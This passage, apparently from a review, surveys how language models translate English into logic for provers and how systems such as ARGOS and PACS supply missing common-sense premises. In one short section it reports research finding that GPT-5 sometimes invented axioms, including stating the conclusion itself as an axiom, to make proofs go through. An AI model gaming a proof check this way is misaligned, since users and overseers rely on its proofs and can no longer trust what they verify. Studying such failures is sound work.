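2. ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))
3. NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror)

The system passes the formulas to Prover9, a first-order prover that works by resolution, as Vampire does. The system answers "true" if Prover9 can prove the statement, "false" if it can prove the negation, and "uncertain" otherwise. Suppose *Black Mirror* is popular. Then Karen binge-watches it (formula 1), so she downloads it (formula 2), which contradicts formula 3. This proves that *Black Mirror* is not popular, so the system correctly answers "false".

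Formula 2 is nevertheless a mistranslation, because its right-to-left direction implies that everything Karen downloads is a Netflix show. If the text also mentioned that she had downloaded a bus timetable, Prover9 could prove that the timetable is a Netflix show and that she binge-watches it. A faithful version would be ∀x (NetflixShow(x) → (BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))). The proof still reaches the correct answer because it uses only the left-to-right direction, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the formulas match the text.

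Logic-LM and LINC deal with bad formulas differently. When a solver rejects a formula, Logic-LM can send the error message back to the language model for correction. If the formulas still do not run, the language model answers the question without the solver. LINC generates ten translations of the same text, runs Prover9 on each, discards those Prover9 cannot read, and takes a majority vote among the remaining answers.

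### The results of 2023

Both groups compared their systems with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning in English before answering. The table gives the scores Pan and colleagues obtained with GPT-4, before any corrections.

| Test | Kind of question | Chain of thought | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Computer-generated deductions of five steps | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | Computer-generated facts and rules | 68.1% | 79.7% |
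| FOLIO | Short texts written by experts | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | Putting objects in order | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT | Puzzles from law school admission tests | 35.1% | 43.0% |

The solver helped on four of the five tests, but translation was already the weak point. Only a third of GPT-4's formalizations of the law school puzzles ran. Error messages helped only with grammar, because Prover9 can report a missing bracket but can't detect a mistranslation, such as Karen's timetable becoming a television show. On FOLIO, the messages raised the share of formalizations that ran from 80% to 86%, while accuracy on those that ran fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%.

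Olausson and colleagues found that LINC's prover helped GPT-4 more on questions that needed longer proofs. With LINC, GPT-4 answered 98.3% of ProofWriter questions correctly, about 26 percentage points more than with chain of thought, and it did nearly as well on five-step proofs as on the shortest. Without the prover, its accuracy fell as the proofs got longer.

On FOLIO, where the language is more natural, LINC scored 72.5% and chain of thought 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two methods made different mistakes, though. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But LINC answered "uncertain" to 57% of the questions, and chain of thought to 41%.

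LINC usually answers "uncertain" when a translation merely leaves something out, because classical logic is monotonic, which means that removing axioms can eliminate conclusions but never add them. GPT-4, reasoning without the prover, could instead draw conclusions that didn't follow. Given that students with an F1 visa must apply for permission to work and that Mike must apply, it concluded that Mike has an F1 visa. Prover9 would not draw that conclusion from a correct translation.

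### Does the solver still help?

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so these gaps are out of date. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) repeated the comparison with models such as GPT-4o. Solvers still helped with puzzles that require a lot of trial and error, but chain of thought was better when the deduction was short or relied on something the text didn't state. Most everyday inferences are like this. It takes one step to conclude that the chair is wet, and people usually don't mention the rule about rain.

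The most recent comparison, *Prove What You Can* (2026), tested five models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. Its hybrid method starts with the model's verdict, then checks it and repairs the doubtful parts. On FOLIO, the hybrid averaged 88.4% and Logic-LM 83.1%, and every other method scored lower. On ProverQA, which requires longer chains of reasoning, the hybrid averaged 78.8% and Logic-LM 73.9%. The models' first verdicts were not reliably better than chain of thought, so the improvement came from the checking and repair.

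Formal checking therefore still helps at least some 2026 models on difficult deductions, though the easier tests are no longer much use for measuring the benefit. All five models scored 100% on PrOntoQA with the hybrid method. Scores on FOLIO may also be close to the maximum achievable, since Olausson and colleagues found errors in 22 of the 204 questions they examined. The strongest models may gain less than Flash-Lite, which is one of Google's small, cheap models.

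Strong models can now write some formal proofs unaided. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models for proofs in a simple logical notation, using abstract problems that require no knowledge of the world. On one basic task, GPT-4.1 succeeded 35% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. Harder tasks remained far from solved. Even the best models often wrote a faulty step in a proof but rejected the same step when they saw it on its own. A prover avoids this inconsistency because it applies the same rules wherever a step occurs.

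### How translations go wrong

Models translate isolated sentences fairly well. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) argues that earlier tests underrated them, and finds that the best chat models have a real grasp of sentence-level logic. Whole problems are harder. In *From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4's translations led a solver to the right answer for 96% of the questions in LogicalDeduction, 74% in FOLIO and 43% in AR-LSAT. The paper proposes translating only the sentences the model is confident about and leaving the rest in English. A prover can't read English, so the language model does the reasoning instead.

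Some translations fail because they omit what readers take for granted. One FOLIO text contains the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read the book *Walden*. GPT-4 translated them as

∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y) → Gains(x, Knowledge))

and Reads(Harry, Walden). Prover9 could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula implied that Harry was a person. As printed, the translation also lacks Book(Walden), which the text does state.

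In another text, GPT-4 compressed "Nazi German politician" into the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician. Prover9 then could not prove that the man was German, since it treats the name of a predicate as an arbitrary label. The opposite mistake is to split one concept in two. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, and Vampire treats the two as unrelated relations.

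A sentence can also have several readings. "Every student read a book" may mean that each student read some book, perhaps a different one, or that they all read the same book. In logic, the two readings differ in the order of the quantifiers, as with Cyc's "every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother". Those two sentences have the same grammar, and people choose the right reading because they know about kings and mothers. A translator without this knowledge would have to guess, so some common sense is needed before the prover can start.

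The hardest errors to notice are formulas that run and look plausible. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes a checklist of them, such as swapping who did something with whom it was done to, or reversing an "if … then". Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2Logic*, print an example without remarking on it. Their sentence is that Rina either is a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug, or is not a student and is aware of it. The formula beneath it is

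(Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)) ∨ (¬Student(Rina) ∧ ¬Aware(Rina)).

If Aware means what it appears to mean, this formula is true exactly when the sentence is false. A prover would still accept it as an axiom.

The sentence "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine" becomes ∀x (Drink(x) → Dependent(x)). This is correct if Drink(x) means "x is a person who regularly drinks coffee", but if it means "x drinks", then everyone who drinks water depends on something. The formula alone does not show which meaning is intended. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) argues that nobody can judge a translation without a list of what its symbols mean. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) adds that a translation also depends on a background theory, the axioms that connect the symbols. Hayes argued the same about "cup" and "bathtub" in 1978.

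### The same problem in different words

Most tests of translation into logic use the same words each time they refer to the same thing, which real writers avoid. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, measured how much this repetition helps language models. Their program finds each expression that occurs at least twice in a problem and collects alternatives from a language model and from dictionaries of synonyms and paraphrases. It then rewrites the sentences, keeps only versions that a separate program scores as very close in meaning to the original, and picks a combination that repeats as little as possible. Human judges rated the rewritten problems between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and the logic.

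GPT-4 then translated the original and reworded problems for a solver. The last column gives the results when GPT-4 also had to keep a table matching all the expressions for each concept to a single symbol.

| Test | Original | Reworded | Reworded, with concept table |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 73.8% | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| ProverQA | 86.8% | 58.2% | 76.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 90.5% | 46.4% | 87.1% |
| LogicalDeduction | 96.0% | 72.0% | 82.8% |
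| ProofWriter, with Prover9 | 95.5% | 65.4% | 91.8% |
| ProofWriter, with the solver PyKE | 83.4% | 58.8% | 78.6% |

Rewording cut the average from 88% to 57%. The formulas mostly still ran, but they no longer fitted together. If one sentence is about students and the next about "the pupil", GPT-4 might write Student in the first formula and Pupil in the second, and the solver cannot connect them. Li and colleagues counted the surplus symbols:

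SDS = (1/|V|) Σ (|f(v)| − 1),

where V is the set of concepts and f(v) the set of symbols that the model used for concept v. A score of 0 means one symbol for each concept. On FOLIO, GPT-4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.34, or about one surplus symbol for every three concepts.

Some rewordings may have changed the meaning slightly, but this can't explain most of the drop, because the concept table brought the average back to 81%. Telling the models to use consistent symbols, with examples, made no significant difference. The table works because the model has to explicitly classify each new expression as referring to an old concept, a new one, or part of one. For example, when "popular show" appears after "show", the model should write Popular(x) ∧ Show(x) instead of creating a single new predicate for the whole phrase.

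The models in this study are no longer current, and newer ones may lose less in translation. But to choose the symbols, a translator still has to know that a pupil is usually a student and a learner driver usually isn't, and logic doesn't supply that knowledge.

### Checking the formulas

NL2Logic is designed to produce grammatically valid formulas. It splits a sentence at its outermost "and", "or", "not" or quantifier, has the language model rewrite each part as a separate sentence, and repeats this until only simple statements remain. An ordinary program then assembles the formula in two passes, first collecting all the names and then writing out the expressions.

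Putra and colleagues tested NL2Logic on thirteen small open models. With most of them, well over 90% of the formulas were grammatical, compared with well under half for many of the models with an earlier method. On FOLIO, eleven of the thirteen answered more questions correctly than with the earlier method, and one rose from 1% to 37%. But accuracy ranged from only 26% to 40%, and guessing among the three possible answers gets about 33%. The largest model, Gemma 2 27B, scored 40% with NL2Logic and 61% with the earlier method. On ProofWriter, whose sentences are short and regular, NL2Logic reaches about 90% with some models, so the weakness lies in handling natural English.

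Splitting sentences also creates new errors. The program sometimes rewrote "John is unable to walk" as the negation of "John is not unable to walk", then took a "not" out of that sentence too, and so on forever. Because it treats each sentence separately, it also fails to connect "John is the father of Alice" with "John is the parent of Alice".

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a translation's meaning as well as its grammar. A program lists each sentence's possible readings, using a detailed grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand, and turns each reading into a formula. The solver Z3 then looks for a situation in which the language model's formula and one of these formulas differ in truth value. If no such situation exists, the two are equivalent and FOL-Proof certifies the translation. It rejects a translation only after comparing it with every reading it can handle, and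 otherwise gives no verdict.

FOL-Proof correctly judged whether each of 2,000 long sentences matched the formula paired with it. Half of the formulas contained one deliberate error. The best language-model judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also about half of the faulty ones. The comparison favors FOL-Proof because the language-model judges were small, with about seven billion parameters or fewer, and Clark and Katz had adjusted their program to the conventions of each test.

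They then used the certificates to decide which questions a reasoner should answer. Each cell below gives the share of all questions the reasoner answered correctly, followed by its accuracy on the questions it answered.

| Which translations the reasoner may use | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first that runs, unchecked | 76.5% / 85.2% | 85.3% / 88.4% | 51.1% / 98.6% |
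| Certified if available, otherwise unchecked | 79.0% / 88.0% | 92.8% / 96.1% | 87.4% / 100% |
| Certified only | 25.5% / 100% | 70.2% / 100% | 56.7% / 100% |

Under the strict rule the system made no mistakes, but it left three quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered, because a single uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem. The strict rule might suit a program that checks a prescription against a rule book, but hardly one that answers ordinary questions. The test sentences also come from a controlled fragment of English, so the system would probably answer a smaller share of questions about a newspaper article.

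A certificate guarantees only that the grammar allows the reading. For example, FOL-Proof accepted a formula meaning "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P", although someone who says "some teacher is not kind" does not mean that no teacher is kind. FOL-Proof also checks sentences one at a time and does not look for synonyms, so it could certify one formula that uses Student and another that uses Pupil, and the reasoner would not connect them.

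The certificates helped models correct their own translations. Of 500 rejected translations, a model fixed 4.8% when told only to try again and 22.8% when given a diagnosis of the fault. It fixed 62.6% when shown the grammar's formulas, but those formulas gave it the answer.

Stronger models can make mistakes that are harder to detect. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for cases in which a model changes the premises to make a proof succeed, and found few, even under conditions designed to encourage them. But when translation and proof were separate stages, GPT-5 sometimes invented axioms while proving, which comparing the two stages can reveal. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistranslated the premises at the start, and language models acting as judges did not detect this. The proof checker accepted the resulting proofs because they followed validly from the wrong premises.

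### George's coins

School word problems lie between everyday texts and mathematics. Davis (2023) gives an example about coins in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*. George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet exactly 31 cents, and she then gives him half of her pennies. How much does George have now?

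George starts with 92 cents. The only way he can make 31 cents is with a quarter and six pennies, which leaves him 61. Harriet now has ten pennies and gives him five, so he ends up with 66 cents. A child can do the arithmetic, but a formalization also needs to include what the child knows about giving:

- A coin that George gives to Harriet becomes hers and stops being his.
- The coins he does not give away remain his.
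- He can pay only with coins he has, and he can't cut one in half.
- "Her pennies" includes the six she has just received. Without them, the answer would be 63 cents.
- Neither of them spends, finds or loses any money in the meantime.

The second and last are further examples of the frame problem. The text states none of the five, and pupils who get the answer wrong probably did not overlook them.

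When Davis wrote this in January 2023, no AI system could solve such problems reliably. In a 2021 test, the best scores were 52% on problems with one arithmetic operation and 34% on problems with two. One program had apparently learned to multiply when a problem contained the word "every" and divide when it contained "each". ChatGPT, released a few weeks earlier, could not reliably identify the fourth child to arrive at a party.

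These results are out of date. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a reported score of 99.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The AIME requires little everyday knowledge, so the score is only indirect evidence about the problem of George's coins. But GPT-4 already did well on common-sense questions, and there is little reason to expect the coin problem to be hard for a current model.

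A right answer does not guarantee a right formalization, however. Davis discusses an earlier experiment in which language models translated competition problems for the proof assistant Isabelle and got a quarter of them perfectly right. The experimenters had marked at least one wrong translation as correct. In that problem, Annie and Barbara meet at the nearest point that is equally far from both of them, then walk up to Charlie. The walk from the meeting point to Charlie is 5 units, but the model's formula made 5 the sum of Annie's and Barbara's distances from Charlie, and that sum is about 34.

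### Why mathematics is easier to formalize

Davis doubted that weak common sense would keep AI from proving formally stated theorems in pure mathematics. He compared this to chess programs, which play superbly but cannot discuss an article in a chess magazine. He was right. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company published it in September 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

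*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), from the company Axiom Math, reports a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math says that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

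Both projects translated human writing into formal logic, as Logic-LM does, but on a far larger scale. They could succeed because of mathematicians' earlier work. Mathematical concepts are exact, so a whole number greater than 1 is either prime or not, whereas a television show can be more or less popular. Mathematicians also agree on the definitions, and large public libraries store them in formal notation, so two agents who write "finite group" mean the same thing. Finally, a theorem includes its premises, so nobody has to add that the numbers in Fermat's equation won't change or disappear during a calculation.

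Translations also need less checking in mathematics. If an agent misstates a step in the middle of a proof, the proof checker usually rejects the later steps. People have to compare only the final theorem, and the definitions it uses, with what they meant. In an everyday text, every sentence becomes an axiom, which the prover accepts without checking. The ProofWriter problems that Olausson and colleagues used have about 19 premises each. If a model translates 98% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all 19 right only about two thirds of the time.

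Mathematical statements can still go wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, all in the formal language Lean. The first is faithful. The second leaves out the condition that the set K is not empty, so it is false. The third has its quantifiers in the wrong order:

- Faithful: ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)
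- Reversed: ∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

The reversed version is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. An attempt to prove the second would fail and expose the mistake. But the third has a one-line proof, and a later author could cite it as if it were the real theorem.

The English sentence also leaves out the condition about the empty set, so mathematicians rely on their readers to fill gaps too. But they have usually written the missing part down somewhere. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) discusses a textbook exercise that cannot be judged on its own because it doesn't define the symbols V and ℒ(V). Earlier pages of the book explain what ℒ(V) means and that the numbers involved may be real or complex, so a translator can look this up. The text about Harry and *Walden* has no earlier page stating that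 Harry is a person.

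## Supplying the everyday facts that a text leaves out

Readers of the text about *Walden* supply the missing fact that Harry is a person without noticing. A prover cannot do this, so even an accurate translation may entail nothing useful. Suppose a report places Anna in Paris and the thief in London at noon on Monday. A faithful translation is

At(anna, paris, noon) ∧ At(thief, london, noon).

Any reader concludes that Anna is not the thief. The formula does not entail this, because it is also true in a situation where Anna is the thief and is in both cities at once. The missing fact is that nobody can be in two places at the same time. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes Lenat and colleagues, who used almost the same example to illustrate what an encyclopedia leaves out and its readers must already know.

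The fact is harder to write down than it looks, since Anna can be in Paris and in France at the same time. The axiom must allow for places that overlap:

∀x ∀p ∀q ∀t (At(x, p, t) ∧ At(x, q, t) → Overlap(p, q)).

A prover also needs the fact that Paris and London do not overlap. It can then show that Anna is not the thief, because otherwise she would be in both cities at noon and the cities would overlap. Cyc's staff wrote such axioms by hand for decades. Two methods published in 2026 have a language model propose axioms when a question requires them.

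### Searching for the missing premise

Abduction means finding assumptions that would settle a question or explain an observation. Here the premises P entail neither the statement in question, Q, nor its negation, and the task is to find a set C of common-sense facts that, together with P, entails one or the other. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) give the example "The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella." This argument becomes valid once someone adds the rule that you should take an umbrella if the report predicts rain.

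A program cannot find such rules by trying every possibility. Suppose a text contains 20 simple statements. Counting their negations, there are 27,360 possible rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and more than three trillion ways to choose three of them. Logic alone cannot determine which of these rules are true. A prover given Q itself as a premise would answer the question immediately, but it would reach the opposite answer just as quickly if given Q's negation.

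LLM-Tres, an earlier method from 2024, searches only for rules that link two statements already in the problem. This keeps the search manageable but excludes many necessary facts. For example, it cannot produce the rule that if Hannah is Sam's mother and Mary is Sam's sister, then Hannah is Mary's mother, because that rule links three statements.

### How ARGOS finds missing facts

Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, search more widely and use a SAT solver to guide a language model. Their system, ARGOS, works in propositional logic, so it replaces a rule about all students with a separate rule for each person in the text. A SAT solver looks for a combination of true and false values that makes every formula in a set true. If no combination makes the premises true and Q false, the premises entail Q.

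ARGOS works in rounds:

1. The solver checks whether the premises and the facts added so far entail Q or its negation. If they do, ARGOS stops.
2. Otherwise the language model answers the question five times, writing out its reasoning each time. If the answers agree strongly enough, ARGOS accepts the majority answer and stops.
3. If they don't, ARGOS takes the solver's list of simple statements that are already certain, called the backbone. It picks one or two of them and asks the model what they imply.
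4. The model scores the resulting rule for common sense and for relevance. ARGOS adds the first rule that scores above 0.3 on both, and starts a new round.

The conditions of each new rule are already certain, so its conclusion becomes certain too, and the next round can use it. ARGOS starts with statements that mention the same people or things as many other statements. If the text contains six facts about John and one about Jane, the question is probably about John.

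The agreement in step 2 has to exceed a threshold that starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 with each added rule. Suppose four of the five answers are "false", each with a confidence of 0.9. The agreement is 4 × 0.9 / 5 = 0.72, so ARGOS accepts "false" after adding three rules, when the threshold is 0.7, even if the rules made no difference to the answers. If the model can't produce an acceptable rule, ARGOS also gives the majority answer.

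Cotnareanu and colleagues illustrate the method with a children's worksheet about the arctic fox, whose brown coat turns white in winter. The question is whether this happens because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. The text doesn't mention what white surfaces do with sunlight, so the solver cannot decide. In a hypothetical run, ARGOS adds three rules:

- If the fox turns white in winter, it reflects the sun.
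- If it reflects the sun, it does not absorb the sun.
- If it does not absorb the sun and turns white in winter, white does not absorb the sun.

The solver can now refute the claim. The third rule is the weakest, since its conclusion about a colour is based on a single fox.

The test for common sense is also weak. On most of the datasets, ARGOS asks the model whether a rule seems contradictory and uses the probability of "No" as the score. A rule passes even if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 65%. A rule can also be free of contradiction without being common sense, such as "If Rina is a student, Rina likes coffee."

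### Puzzles with the common sense removed

Few existing tests require this kind of abduction, so Cotnareanu and colleagues altered some. In 108 FOLIO problems, people replaced a phrase with an equivalent one, such as "NBA player" with "pro basketball player", so that the proof needed a rule connecting the two. CLUTRR has 1,000 questions about family relationships. Researchers normally give solvers a handwritten list of kinship rules, but Cotnareanu's team withheld it. They also deleted rules at random from 59 ProntoQA problems. QUAIL, a reading test based on web pages, already left a lot unstated.

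The table shows the results with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. All questions are true-or-false, so guessing gets about half right.

| Method | FOLIO | CLUTRR | ProntoQA | QUAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and solver, nothing added (SAT-LM) | 43% | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| LLM-Tres | 63% | 51% | 83% | 60% |
| Logic-of-Thought, which adds only what already follows | 69% | 70% | 97% | 56% |
| One chain of thought | 68% | 68% | 90% | 65% |
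| Majority of 20 chains of thought | 71% | 69% | 95% | 68% |
| ARGOS | 81% | 76% | 97% | 82% |

ARGOS did much better than the other methods on FOLIO and QUAIL, though its ten-point lead over the majority vote on FOLIO is only about 11 questions. It scored about the same as the majority vote on CosmosQA, another reading test, and on e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Its lead on FOLIO was also smaller with a larger model, Llama 3 70B, where ARGOS scored 80% and the majority vote 77%.

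On CLUTRR, Cotnareanu and colleagues restored the full list of kinship rules and found that the rules ARGOS had added never changed the correct answer. In 65% of the problems, the added rules included something new that the proof needed.

ARGOS has more trouble when a text contradicts what is usually true. In one problem, Fido is either a Bengal tiger or a cat, but the model associates the name with dogs. Another problem is about a horse called Detroit City. People drop the usual assumption in such cases, but ARGOS adds its rules to classical logic without the exceptions McCarthy and Reiter allowed for, so it cannot withdraw a rule that turns out not to apply.

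### When people don't share the same beliefs

ARGOS assumes that common sense is a single body of facts that contradicts neither itself nor the text. If so, it doesn't matter which facts the program finds. If one set led to Q and another to its negation, the two sets together would contradict the text or each other, which the assumption rules out.

But people do disagree about everyday matters. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, therefore redefine the goal. If S is the text, c the statement in question and L(R) everything that person R believes, the abductive probability of c is

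AP(S, c) = E_R[1(S ∧ L(R) ⊢ c)].

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". The expression 1(…) equals 1 if c follows from the text and a person's beliefs, and 0 otherwise, and E_R averages over all people. The statement c counts as true if more people would conclude that it is true than false. Nobody can list all of a person's beliefs, so the PACS system samples a few at a time from a language model until there are enough to decide whether c is true. It repeats this to get K sets of beliefs and estimates AP as the share of sets that lead to c.

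Their example is whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts. A simplified version has four statements: it is a birthday party (true), the invitation asks for gifts (false), the host expects a gift, and Sam should bring one. The last two are open, which leaves four combinations of true and false. PACS prefers steps that bring an answer closer, and measures this by

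score = (combinations left) × (statements still open) + 1,

where lower is better.

| Beliefs added | Combinations left | Statements open | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| If a gift is expected, Sam should bring one | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Hosts expect gifts at birthday parties | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both of these | 1 | 0 | 1 |

PACS would therefore explore the belief about hosts first. Both beliefs together imply that Sam should bring a gift. Another person might believe that hosts expect gifts only if they ask for them, and that a guest shouldn't bring an unexpected gift. Those beliefs are just as consistent with the text and lead to the opposite answer.

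Suppose PACS samples ten sets of beliefs, and seven lead to bringing a gift. The estimate is 0.7, so the answer is yes. But ten is a small sample. If people were evenly divided, seven or more of ten independent samples would still favour the gift about 17% of the time. The sets that PACS samples are also not independent, because they share their early steps to save computation.

In the program that Cotnareanu and colleagues tested, the solver only counts combinations to rank the steps. The language model writes the final answer for each set of beliefs, although in theory the solver decides when a set settles the question. PACS then takes a majority vote of these answers. The table gives its results with Llama 3 8B and then with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Beam-IF is a similar search that ranks steps by their wording instead of their logic. Disamb-QA tests ambiguous pronouns.

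| Method | FOLIO | CosmosQA | QUAIL | Disamb-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 20 chains of thought | 71% / 77% | 80% / 90% | 70% / 75% | 81% / 92% |
| Beam-IF | 74% / 78% | 82% / 88% | 74% / 82% | 72% / 88% |
| ARGOS | 78% / 80% | 82% / 90% | 73% / 80% | 80% / 83% |
| PACS | 82% / 88% | 82% / 91% | 80% / 84% | 88% / 93% |

PACS matched or beat every other method. With the 8B model, it also equalled GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open reasoning model from August 2025 that scored 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QUAIL by majority vote. Neither PACS nor ARGOS has results with the leading closed models, which may need less help.

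These scores do not show that PACS can estimate what most people believe, because the test's writers chose the one correct answer to each question. A better test would compare PACS's estimates with survey responses. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used a survey in which 2,046 people rated 4,407 statements. Participants disagreed even about sayings that sound obvious. Only 12 of the 21 who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it.

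Nguyen and colleagues scored each statement by how much people agreed about it and how well they predicted one another's answers. They calculated the same score for simulated populations sampled from 35 language models. Scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The best model's scores correlated with people's at 0.43, and those of Llama 3 8B, which is the same size as the model PACS uses, at −0.06. Many models gave nearly all their probability to one answer, so sampling them repeatedly would make people look more unanimous than they are. The study covered isolated statements and did not test PACS, but its results are a good reason to doubt that PACS's votes represent a human population.

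The same survey suggests that ARGOS's simpler assumption is safest for facts about the physical world, because people agreed more about facts than opinions, and more about the physical world than about social life. Many people would disagree about the gift, for example, but few would dispute that Anna can't be in Paris and London at once.

### Proofs from invented premises

A proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. A program that can freely add premises can prove almost anything. In an example from Feng and Hunter, a spider's web is torn, and the claim is that a large insect recently escaped. The claim follows if torn webs result from trapped prey escaping, but it conflicts with the premise that a small insect fled. If the added premise is that wind tears webs, the claim remains undecided.

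Their program used the language model DeepSeek v3.2 to write one chain of reasoning towards each claim and another away from it, and the model could do both. The solver found that more claims followed when the model wrote more steps towards them. On a set of short stories, the share of claims found to follow rose from 50% with no added premise to 62% with one step and 72% with three. All of these claims were supposed to follow, so the figures do not show how often extra steps would "prove" a false claim.

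*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* shows what can happen when a model needs a proof but lacks a premise. In one example, the text states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last Summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting the Games to the host city. GPT-5 instead added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". Of the 105 cases of invented axioms that the paper classified, 59 were of this kind. Another 12 introduced contradictions, from which a prover can derive anything. In 17 cases GPT-5 had added ordinary knowledge of the world. The paper counts these cases as unfaithful because the premises did not contain that knowledge, although ARGOS is designed to supply knowledge of this kind.

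The model may also have reached an answer before it writes the premises, and in some experiments the researchers supply the answer. One prompt in the survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) asks the model for facts that would make a query provable when it is not yet so. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for abduction, uses a more neutral prompt that also accepts a fact that disproves the query. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) told the model whether one statement supported or contradicted another and asked for the missing steps. For example, the model linked the smell of landfills to the claim that they are a bad way to handle rubbish through steps about harmful gases, air pollution and human health. Although the model was told how the statements were related, the solver classified only 55.5% of the pairs correctly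 using the added steps, up from 42.6% without them.

ARGOS is less open to this objection when it proposes rules. Its prompts for writing and scoring them contain facts from the text but not the question, so the model can't work backwards from a preferred answer. But the same model is then given the question and votes on the answer. When Cotnareanu and colleagues removed this vote and relied on the solver, accuracy on FOLIO fell from 81% to 59%. On CLUTRR, where the language and the rules are more regular, it fell only from 76% to 72%.

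### What the solver contributes

The solver may seem unnecessary if the model supplies the premises and often the answer too. The solver can detect that something is missing, but *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) finds that language models also do this well, scoring about 0.93 out of 1. In ARGOS, the solver also supplies the backbone that guides the search, but choosing statements at random instead lowered the FOLIO score only from 81% to 79%. PACS's lead over Beam-IF is larger, but the solver may not account for the whole lead, because Beam-IF also relies on its single best path instead of a vote.

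How much the solver contributes also depends on the formulas it is given. In one example from PACS, a parent no longer walks their daughter to the bus stop, and the question is whether this is because she is getting old enough to go without the parent. The program translates the answer as "if she is old enough, she walks out alone". The premises already include that she walks out alone, so this formula is true no matter what the "if" clause says. The translation dropped "because", and the three common-sense steps that the model wrote had no effect on whether the formula was true.

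Unlike a vote, a solver that checks the whole proof guarantees that the conclusion depends only on the text and a short list of added premises, which anyone can read. If Sam's friends disagree about the gift, they can trace the dispute to the premise that hosts expect gifts, remove it and run the solver again. A model's written reasoning may also mention this belief, but its answer may not depend on it.

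How well people can use such lists is still unclear. Cotnareanu and colleagues checked some of ARGOS's reasoning by hand and, among correct answers on FOLIO, judged it sound 85% of the time, compared with 72% for ordinary chains of thought. Whenever the solver settled the question, the added facts were correct, useful and new, but Cotnareanu and colleagues do not report how many questions this covered. They also reviewed 50 proposed rules and found that ARGOS's test for common sense had misjudged 24% of them, so a reader would have mistakes to catch.

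*ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments, gives users some help with checking formal rules. A language model turns a request in plain English into a formal rule, with a glossary entry for each new symbol. A second model call checks for problems, such as a rule that doesn't match the request, and the tool shows them as warnings without blocking the rule. The user decides whether to accept the rule, but may find a false premise hard to spot if it sounds like common sense. The hand checks of ARGOS do not measure that difficulty, because researchers who knew the system did the checking.
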